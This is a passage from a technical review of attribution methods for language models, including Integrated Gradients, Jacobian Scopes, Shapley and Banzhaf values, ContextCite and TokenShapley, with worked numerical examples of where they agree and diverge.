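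People who rely on the estimate often use it to draw up a shortlist. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes a search for word changes that make translation systems fail. The paper calls the first-order approximation "imperfect", so the search runs the model on each of the 50 most promising replacements before choosing.

### Integrated Gradients and its paths

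If the gradient at one point can mislead, an obvious remedy is to take it at many points, as Integrated Gradients does on the straight path from the reference to the input. For a token with embedding e and reference embedding e′, the score is

(e − e′) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

Here g(α) is the token's gradient when all the embeddings are a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input. If the reference is all zeros, the formula differs from Gradient×Input only in using the average gradient along this path instead of the gradient at the input.

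Completeness follows from the chain rule, by which the rate at which the target score changes with α is the sum of (e − e′) · g(α) over all tokens. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the total change in the target score equals the sum of the tokens' scores.

In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the sum against that total and add steps if it is not close enough.

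The straight line is one of many possible paths, and the choice of path can change the scores. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs, each input scores one half because both move together from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the first input moves to 1 before the second, the first scores 0, because the product stays at 0 while the second input is 0, and the second scores 1. Both pairs of scores are complete, since each sums to the change in the output, which is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

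Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* how close such methods stay to an ordinary gradient. They consider any method whose scores are complete, give zero to inputs that the function ignores, and add up when functions are added. For a smooth function, these scores equal the gradient times the difference between input and reference, plus a remainder. If the method also responds in a controlled way to small changes in the function, the function's maximum curvature limits the size of the remainder. For a linear function the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. But the limit also grows with the number of input dimensions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each has four million dimensions, so for a language model the theorem allows these methods to disagree widely.

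For text, the path passes through points that don't correspond to any word. For example, the point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "fine" is (0.5, 0), which is not the embedding of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that even the all-zero input "does not correspond to a valid input" for a text network. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limit of unimportance. This argument supports the starting point but doesn't cover the points in between. They also worry that Shapley methods evaluate combinations of input and reference unlike anything in the training data, but the same worry applies to their own path.

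Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this path in a Llama 3.2 model. Near the zero reference, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They attribute this to attention sinks, early positions that draw attention regardless of their content. Further along, the highest values often fell on function words such as "and". The averaged map gave so much weight to early tokens that it obscured "Columbia", which the plain gradient had highlighted and which they considered decisive. They judged "Columbia" decisive partly because that seemed plausible, but the large gradients near zero are a property of the model and don't depend on that judgement.

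Several researchers have tried to keep the path closer to real words. Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a series of points chosen to be near vocabulary words. Each number in the embedding may only rise or only fall from the reference to the input, so that a sum can approximate the integral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds vocabulary words near each one, and adjusts the path to meet the same condition. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and few words will lie between two others in every dimension, so the condition makes it hard to keep the path near real words. The model's input can also still be strange text, because a sequence of real words need not make a sentence.

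*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) objects to moving all the words at once. Its method moves one word at a time, leaves the rest of the sentence intact, and where possible starts from the "mask" token, which some models learn in training to treat as a missing word. Because only one embedding moves, completeness implies that the word's total score equals the target score on the full sentence minus the score with the word masked, if the sum along the path is accurate. This difference is a replacement effect, which two forward passes can measure without gradients.

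### When the path crosses a jump

The proof of completeness assumes that the target score changes continuously along the path. Many current language models break this assumption. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch experts, which can make the output jump.

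Gradients on either side of a jump do not reflect the jump. If the target score rises by 5.0 between the reference and the input, and 2.0 of that comes from jumps, the exact integral of the gradients is 3.0. The scores therefore omit 40% of the change, even with smaller integration steps.

Nguyen measured this on 60 questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, using a zero reference and the logit of each generated token. The completeness error was the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at each point, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

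Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every point on the path used the experts chosen for the real prompt. The median error fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Freezing reduced the error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, erratic errors, and freezing changed them substantially but did not make them low and stable.

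So expert switching explains much, but not all, of the error. A different kind of language model, whose discrete choices stay fixed along the path, still had a 13% error after 2,048 steps. Freezing the experts also changes what is being explained, because the model would not normally use those experts on the partial inputs.

Scores with errors this large cannot serve as shares of a total, but they may still rank the tokens usefully. In Nguyen's tests, for 91% of the generated tokens, removing tokens in order of their scores did more damage than removing them in random order. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed.

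### Jacobian Scopes and the word "causal"

Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes drop the path and return to the gradient at the actual prompt. Just before producing its logits, a model has a single vector y, the final hidden state, which it multiplies by a token-specific vector to get each token's logit. Liu and colleagues' main innovation is to choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and score each input token by how strongly a tiny change in its embedding can push y in that direction. Each choice of v takes one backward pass and explains a different property of the output.

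- Semantic Scope uses the vector of one output token. The score is then the gradient norm of that token's logit, the 0.54 of the film example.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small push changes the whole probability distribution most. It suits cases such as translation, where several next words may be equally good.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. A longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the score measures influence on the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for continuing series of numbers.

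Fisher Scope measures sensitivity by the curvature of the KL divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It cannot use the gradient, which is zero for every token because the divergence is at its minimum when the embedding is unchanged. Liu and colleagues can calculate the curvature from the model's current probabilities. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the single direction they keep accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

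To test the scores, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the average fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six models, two datasets and 1,000 passages from each. The results for two of the models on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a story passage, include a second version of the test that used padding tokens instead of zeros:

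| Order of removal | Llama 3.2 1B, zeros | Llama 3.2 1B, padding | Gemma 3 1B, zeros | Gemma 3 1B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 | 1.36 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 0.80 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

With zero vectors, the best version of Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Most of the margins were small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random order. For Gemma 3 1B, Scope's large advantage over Integrated Gradients disappeared when padding tokens replaced the zero vectors.

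Liu and colleagues call their scores "causal" and argue that good results on this test imply that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The word has a sound basis, because a derivative is the limiting effect of an intervention on one embedding and concerns this particular prompt, as the strong claim requires.

But the method moves a token's embedding only slightly, so it stays far from any other token's embedding. The test doesn't show what happens when one word replaces another, because it removes up to a fifth of the tokens together and puts zeros or padding in their place. A method could pass by finding a good group of tokens while misjudging the effect of replacing any one of them with a real word. Liu and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section. Under the heading "Linearized causality", they restrict the causal reading to the immediate neighbourhood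 of the input and place the method closer to Integrated Gradients than to explicit interventions. When Semantic Scope links the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia", it identifies a word worth testing by running the model again with a different university in the prompt.

### A change in the logits that leaves the probabilities alone

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise an objection that applies even to infinitesimal moves. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit changes no probability. Adding the same smooth function of the input to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged for every prompt, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, which can be anything.

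Suppose the only possible outputs in the film example are "yes", with probability 0.9, and "no", with probability 0.1, and the added function has a gradient of (−0.2, 0.5) at "fine".

| Gradient at "fine" | Original model | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "yes" | (0.2, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Logit of "no" | (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.6) |
| Log-probability of "yes" | (0.05, −0.06) | (0.05, −0.06) |
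| Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" | (0.5, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.6) |

The score of the word "fine", measured on the logit of "yes", is 0.54 in the first model and zero in the second, although the two models behave identically.

The last two rows contain the reply to the objection. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of that token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Anything added to every logit appears in both terms and cancels, as Srinivas and Fleuret prove in their appendix. It also cancels in the difference between two logits. Recent work often uses such targets. *ABLE* uses the log-probability of each answer option, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" when a model rates a patient's risk. Among the Jacobian Scopes, the objection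 applies to Semantic Scope, which uses a single logit, but not to Fisher Scope, which depends on changes in the probabilities.

The choice between logit and log-probability makes a difference in ordinary models too. When Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to both for the same generated token, the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.57.

Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients usually look sensible if they can be arbitrary. They suspected that an image classifier's logits contain information about what typical images of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. To test this, they trained some networks to strengthen the information about typical images and others to weaken it. Gradients from the strengthened networks were better at finding unimportant pixels, even when those pixels were tested on an ordinary network. A sensible-looking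 map of logit gradients may therefore partly reflect what the model has learned about how its data look, as well as how it classifies them.

Log-probabilities also have problems as targets. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a very fine ripple to the target can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. For example, a ripple 0.001 high that oscillates fast enough can change a gradient entry by 1. Two models can therefore have nearly the same outputs but very different gradients, though nothing suggests that trained models contain ripples designed to deceive.

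A more common problem is that the gradient of the log-probability shrinks when the model is confident. With two possible outputs, it equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the probability of the other answer. That probability is 0.1 in the example, and it would be 0.001 if the model were 99.9% sure of "yes". Every token would then have a tiny gradient, even one whose replacement would reverse the answer. The logit difference avoids this shrinkage, so it is often the better target when there is a clear rival answer.

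Even with a suitable target, the gradient only supports claims about very small changes to embeddings. In the example, the gradient of the log-probability is (0.05, −0.06), which has a norm of about 0.08. This means that if the embedding of "fine" in this prompt moves a very short distance while every other embedding stays fixed, the log-probability of "yes" changes by at most about 0.08 times that distance.

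## The Shapley position: a token matters by its average contribution across contexts

Leave-one-out effects and input gradients both start from the complete prompt and change one token, either by removing it or by altering it slightly. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the complete prompt is only one of the contexts in which a token can contribute. If tokens are added to the calculation one at a time, with each keeping its place in the sentence, a token's contribution depends on which others are already there. Any single order of adding them divides the whole change in the target score among the tokens, but another order divides it differently, and nothing about the model makes one order the right one. The Shapley value averages each token's contribution over all the orders, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

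The argument is strongest when someone needs to divide a total, such as a payment to the publishers whose passages a chatbot drew on. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, in which case dividing the payment by leave-one-out effects would leave both publishers unpaid. In the simplest case, the Shapley value gives each of them half.

### Two orders for "not good"

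Suppose a sentiment model scores praise above zero and criticism below it. Computing Shapley values requires a value function v that gives a target score to every coalition, meaning every subset of tokens treated as present. For the phrase "not good", let v be 0 with no tokens, 1 with "good" alone, −0.2 with "not" alone and −1 with both.

| Order of adding | "good" adds | "not" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
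| "good", then "not" | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8 | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.1 | −1.1 | −1 |

The Shapley value of "good" is +0.1, but deleting "good" from the actual phrase raises the score from −1 to −0.2, so its leave-one-out effect is −0.8. The signs differ because the Shapley value averages the −0.8 that "good" adds after "not" with the +1 that it adds on its own. The actual phrase contains "not", so only the −0.8 describes the effect of "good" there, which is to lower the score.

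### The formula and the axioms

For token i in a prompt of n tokens, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the tokens in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the tokens before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders. With three tokens, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two other tokens alone and 1/3 for the pair.

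Each coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n. The leave-one-out effect is the term in which S contains all the other tokens, so its weight is 1/2 for the two-token input "not good" and 1/1,000 for a 1,000-token prompt.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every value function.

- **Completeness** (or efficiency): the scores sum to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens).
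- **Symmetry**: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that lacks both i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- **Dummy**: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Additivity**: for two value functions v and w, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also gives another way to calculate the scores. It rewrites the value function as a sum of simple functions, each of which equals a fixed amount if a certain set of tokens is present and zero otherwise. For "not good", the amounts are 1 if "good" is present, −0.2 if "not" is present and a further −1.8 if both are present. Completeness and the dummy axiom assign the 1 to "good" and the −0.2 to "not". Completeness and symmetry split the −1.8 equally. Additivity then lets us sum the parts, giving 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for "good" and −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1 for "not".

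The same breakdown explains the leave-one-out effects. Deleting either word removes the whole interaction of −1.8, so the effects are 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for "good" and −0.2 − 1.8 = −2.0 for "not". Their sum is −2.8 because it includes the interaction twice.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues question the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). A game theory textbook they cite calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent" as the others. They describe an alternative rule that gives dummies nothing and divides the total equally among the remaining players. This rule satisfies every axiom except additivity. It would give "good" and "not" −0.5 each, so whether "good" gets a positive or negative score depends on additivity.

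There are two good replies. The first is that additivity has a natural meaning for a language model. The log-probability of a two-token answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so additivity ensures that the scores for the whole answer are the sums of the scores for its parts. The second is that Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value without additivity. They used consistency instead, which requires that a token's score not fall if the token adds at least as much as before to every coalition.

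Equal division breaks this rule. Suppose a second model gives −1.2 to "not" and −2 to "not good", with the other values unchanged. "Good" still adds 1 on its own and −0.8 after "not", but equal division lowers its score from −0.5 to −1. The Shapley value of "good" stays at 0.1. Anyone who wants a token's score to depend on what that token adds will find consistency hard to give up, so there is a strong case that the Shapley value is the right way to divide a total. But the axioms don't specify the value function, including what the model receives in place of an absent token, and none of them concerns the effect of editing the full prompt.

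### Estimating the average

An exact calculation requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n tokens. That is just over a million coalitions for 20 tokens, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more tokens than that.

Analysts can instead draw random orders of the tokens, add the tokens one by one in each order, and average the change each token makes. The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error halves when the number of orders quadruples. The changes in each order sum to the same total, so even a rough estimate satisfies completeness. But 100 orders of a 1,000-token prompt take about 100,000 runs of the model, compared with 1,001 for leave-one-out effects.

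KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a formula that starts from the score with no tokens and adds a fixed amount φᵢ for each token present. The formula must match the scores of the empty and complete inputs exactly. Every coalition in between, with s tokens, has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

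where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten tokens, the weight is 0.1 for a coalition of one or nine tokens and 0.0014 for a coalition of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values.

For "not good", the two amounts must sum to −1 and come as close as possible to the single-word scores, which are 1 for "good" and −0.2 for "not". The best fit is again 0.1 for "good" and −1.1 for "not". It misses both scores by 0.9 because a formula that adds a separate amount for each word cannot represent negation.

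*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on classifiers simple enough for an exact calculation. The two methods almost never ranked the features in the same order. This is a strict test, though, because a single swapped pair of features is enough to fail it.

### Averages that weight the coalitions differently

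The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, weights every coalition equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every order equally. With two tokens this makes no difference, so "good" and "not" still score 0.1 and −1.1. With more tokens the two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model answers only if all ten sentences of a passage are present, and v is 1 when it answers and 0 otherwise. Each sentence has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.1. Its Banzhaf value is about 0.002, because only one of the 512 coalitions of the other sentences is complete. The Banzhaf values sum to about 0.02 rather than 1, so they don't satisfy completeness.

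*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a popular method for tracing answers to documents, computes something close to a Banzhaf value. It divides the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and fits a linear formula to the effects of random ablations. According to *AttriBoT* (Liu and colleagues), each ablation randomly keeps or removes each source, and one forward pass then gives the probability p of the original response. *ContextCite* converts p to ln(p / (1 − p)) because a straight line fits poorly to numbers confined between 0 and 1. Each source's weight in the fitted formula is its score.

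In one example, 32 ablations were enough for ContextCite to estimate weights for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so it uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This works if only a handful of sentences matter.

If each source has an even chance of staying, the weights would equal the Banzhaf values of the converted probability, given enough ablations and no Lasso penalty. For the four scores of "not good", this fit gives "good" a weight of 0.1 and "not" a weight of −1.1, and it misses each score by 0.45. The Lasso penalty could reduce the 0.1 to zero, and "good" would then seem not to matter.

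*ContextCite* interprets each weight as the effect of ablating a source, and Liu and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to leave-one-out effects. Both descriptions are accurate if the sources contribute separately, because leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are then equal. Sentences probably contribute more separately than words do, and *ContextCite* reports that linear formulas often fit well. When sources interact, the weight instead measures what a sentence adds when about half of the others are missing. The AT2 scores of Cohen-Wang and colleagues have the same meaning.

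### Shapley values for random output

The Shapley axioms assume that each coalition has one value, but a target score that depends on generated text can vary from run to run. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when the score varies.

Completeness fails if the analyst reruns the model for every comparison. In the "not good" example, the model's output for "good" alone is added when scoring "good" and subtracted when scoring "not", so it normally cancels out. If the model returns 1.0 the first time and 0.8 the second, "good" scores 0.1 and "not" scores −1.0, which sum to −0.9 instead of −1. Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it restores completeness and reduces the number of model runs. Naudot and colleagues also analyse a method that needs less computation because it calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring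 features, leaving the rest of the prompt in place.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy | Approximate runs for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new run each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored results | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The entries for the dummy axiom are weaker than they look, because the axiom guarantees a score of zero only if adding the feature leaves every measured value unchanged. A feature that has no influence on the model will still usually get a non-zero score, since two random answers rarely give the same value. Storing results doesn't prevent this, because the coalitions with and without the feature still have separate random answers. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may seldom hold in practice, and warn that stored results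 can make a model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, and using the log-probability of a fixed answer as the target score removes it.

To test the methods, Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms and asked for the likely disease. They valued each coalition, or subset of symptoms, by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. Scores from stored results agreed most consistently with the standard Shapley values, while leave-one-out effects fluctuated more. Because the test used standard Shapley values as the reference, it doesn't show which method best predicts the effect of deleting one symptom from the full list.

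### Exact values for a simpler predictor

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to trace a word in an answer to tokens in the supplied documents. It avoids running the language model on many coalitions by computing Shapley values for a much simpler predictor. For each document token, the method stores an entry containing the token and a vector that encodes the text before it. To score an answer word, it encodes the question and the answer so far, then finds the entries with the nearest vectors. In all the experiments, the predictor used only the nearest entry, so a coalition's value was 1 if its nearest entry held the answer word and 0 otherwise.

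Suppose the answer word is "Paris" and the nearest entries, starting with the closest, are "Paris", "Lyon" and another "Paris". Averaging each entry's contribution over the six orders in which the entries can be added gives scores of 0.83, −0.17 and 0.33. These are exact, complete Shapley values for the nearest-neighbour predictor, not the language model. A coalition leaves entries out of the store, but the language model never runs on a shortened prompt, so the stored vectors still encode words that the coalition treats as absent.

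The method also allows a positive score only for a token identical to the answer word. In a document about France, the word "France" can never have a positive score for the answer "Paris", however strongly the model relied on it. The vectors may not come from the model that wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues refer to an embedding model and give a vector length of 768, whereas the hidden states of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers.

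The method is still good at finding supporting text. For answers by a Llama 3 model, it identified the passage marked in the QuoteSum dataset 92.5% of the time, against 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states directly. This may help a person checking the answer find the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model itself on one of their five datasets. They removed the top-scored sentences from news articles and measured how much the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama 3, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 ablations and 0.88 with 8. The sentences that TokenShapley finds therefore tend to matter to the model, but its scores justify running the removal test and cannot replace it.

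### Credit and advice

Most of Kumar and colleagues' objections concern the use of Shapley values to decide what to change. In one example, a model multiplies its inputs, which vary independently around an average of zero. Every input gets the same Shapley value, whatever its size. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. But raising the first input by 1 changes the output to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 changes it to 11.

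A defender can answer that the scores compare each input with its average. Replacing either input with zero makes the output zero, so the two inputs are equally important in that comparison. The example shows that the scores don't measure the effects of other changes.

Another example has a single input x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input's Shapley value is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would help, but at x = 2 the output falls to 1. Averaging over orders can't explain this mistake, because there is only one input. The mistake is using a comparison with the average output to predict the effect of changing x to some other value. The interventional position has the same limit, since the effect of replacing "France" with "Italy" doesn't reveal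 the effect of replacing it with "Spain".

A more specific problem is that Shapley values depend on what counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of every feature, even if the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could then report different scores.

Tokenisation can cause similar trouble. Suppose a tokeniser splits "good" into two pieces, and neither piece adds anything alone. The amounts in the earlier breakdown are still 1, −0.2 and −1.8, but three players now share the −1.8. Each half of "good" scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and "not" scores −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The word "good" now has a total of −0.2 instead of +0.1, although the model treats the phrase as before. Treating whole words as players avoids the problem, if the analyst decides this in advance and reports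 it.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that users understand what the average means. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize Shapley scores more directly in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of features sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its features were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing only an irrelevant feature never changes the prediction.

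The main example is a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The input is all zeros, so the output is 0.

| Feature | Output if only this feature changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.12 |

Feature 1 is irrelevant but has the largest score in absolute terms, while changing any of the others reverses the output. The value of a coalition here is the average output when its features keep their current values and the rest are equally likely to be 0 or 1. With no features fixed, the classifier returns 1 for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, an average of 0.19. With feature 1 fixed at 0, it returns 1 for 3 of the 8 remaining inputs, which raises the average to 0.38. Fixing feature 1 also adds 0.25 to the value of every coalition of one or two other features.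 It adds nothing only when features 2, 3 and 4 are all fixed, the only case that matches the actual input.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input in 62% of the functions, and in about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 0.16% of the pairs. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions where an irrelevant feature has the highest score for some input.

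The proof rules out any general guarantee that features with higher Shapley values matter more for the prediction at hand. It doesn't show how often Shapley values misrank features in language models, because trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions.

Someone who holds the Shapley position can accept the example and still defend the score. The classifier returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0, so the score is correct that feature 1's value raises the average output across all the contexts. The score is wrong only when read as a measure of what changing feature 1 would do to this input, which is what matters for the strong claim.

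### Corrected value functions

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva later narrowed their criticism, attributing the problem to the usual value function and not to the Shapley formula. Their corrected definitions depend on whether the output stays the same instead of on its average size. In the version based on sufficient sets, a coalition has the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't.

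For the classifier with four features, only coalitions that contain features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee the output, so those three features score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores zero. Averaging how often the output stays the same would only reverse the signs of this classifier's original scores, leaving feature 1 with the largest score.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a second example, in which the only relevant feature has an ordinary score of 0 and two irrelevant features have scores of 0.083 and −0.5. The corrected scores are 1 for the relevant feature and 0 for the others. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) recommends against using the ordinary definition because nobody knows in advance when it will mislead.

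The correction is harder to apply to a language model because a guarantee has to hold for every possible replacement of the absent tokens, and some replacement will often change the answer. If only the complete prompt guarantees "Paris" after "The capital of France is", each of the five words scores 0.2, so the scores don't distinguish between them. Létoffé and colleagues also define explanations relative to a sample of the model's behaviour, and a sample of plausible replacements would be a more practical test for text.

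Even corrected scores don't give the effect of a single edit. If either of two statements in a prompt is enough to guarantee the answer, each scores one half, but replacing just one of them changes nothing. A Shapley value describes a token's share of a total under a stated value function. For the phrase "not good", if we delete absent words and average over both orders of adding the words, "good" contributes +0.1 and "not" contributes −1.1 to the change in the score from 0 to −1.

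## Redundant, interacting and saturated tokens: one example scored four ways

The leave-one-out effect, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can all agree if each token makes its own separate contribution. They part when tokens repeat one another, work only together, or supply more evidence than the model needs. A function small enough to work by hand has all three features. Suppose a prompt has five tokens, a to e, and the target score is

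f = 3(a + b − ab) + c·d² + min(1, 2e)

Each letter stands for the presence of one token. Presence is 1 when the token has its own embedding, 0 when a reference embedding replaces it, and between 0 and 1 on the straight line joining the two embeddings. In the actual prompt every presence is 1, so f = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. In the reference every presence is 0, so f = 0.

| Score | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
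|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

A leave-one-out effect is the change in the output when one letter is set to 0. Removing a leaves the first term at 3 because b is still there. Removing either c or d lowers the second term from 1 to 0, and removing e does the same to the third term.

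The gradient for a is 3(1 − b), which is zero when b = 1. The gradient for c is d² = 1, and for d it is 2cd = 2. The third term is flat once e passes 0.5, so the gradient for e is zero. Removing a token lowers its presence by exactly 1, so each gradient is also a straight-line prediction of the leave-one-out effect. The predictions are correct for a, b and c, but the prediction for d is twice the true effect, and the prediction for e is zero even though removing e changes the output.

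Integrated Gradients moves all five presences from 0 to 1 together and averages each gradient along that path. When every presence equals t, the gradient 3(1 − t) averages 1.5, t² averages 1/3 and 2t² averages 2/3. The gradient for e is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 1.

A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the tokens are added in random order. Token a adds 3 if it comes before b and nothing if it comes after, so it averages 1.5. Token c adds 1 only if d is already there, which happens in half the orders, so it averages 0.5. Token e always adds 1.

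Deleting a and b together lowers f by 3, from 5 to 2, which is the largest loss that any pair of deletions can cause. Neither the leave-one-out effects nor the gradients indicate this loss.

### What the three terms look like in text

The first term represents redundancy. Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and later calls Warsaw her birthplace, and the question asks where she was born. Let a and b stand for the two phrases, each treated as one token. Either is enough for the answer, so deleting only one changes nothing, and each scores zero. Those scores are accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the information about her birthplace didn't matter, because it contributes 3 of the 5 points.

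The second term represents words that affect the output only in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and this match supports the verdict. Scores for single tokens cannot show that the two occurrences count as a pair. If c and d are the two occurrences, deleting either one breaks the match and lowers the output by 1. Their leave-one-out effects therefore sum to 2, although deleting both also lowers the output by only 1.

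Because d is squared, the score changes steeply with d near the actual prompt and hardly at all near the reference. Halving d's presence lowers the score by 0.75, and removing the rest lowers it by only another 0.25. The gradient reflects only the steep part near the actual prompt, so it ranks d above every other token.

The third term represents saturation. In "The meal was superb", a sentiment model might give the same score if the final word were only half as positive. Weakening "superb" slightly would then leave the score unchanged, while removing it would lower the score by the full point.

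Splitting the surplus evidence between two tokens turns saturation into redundancy. If min(1, e₁ + e₂) replaces min(1, 2e), the review has two positive words, either of which is enough to reach the maximum of 1. Each word's leave-one-out effect is now 0, compared with 1 for the single word. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each word 0.5, so the total for the evidence stays at 1.

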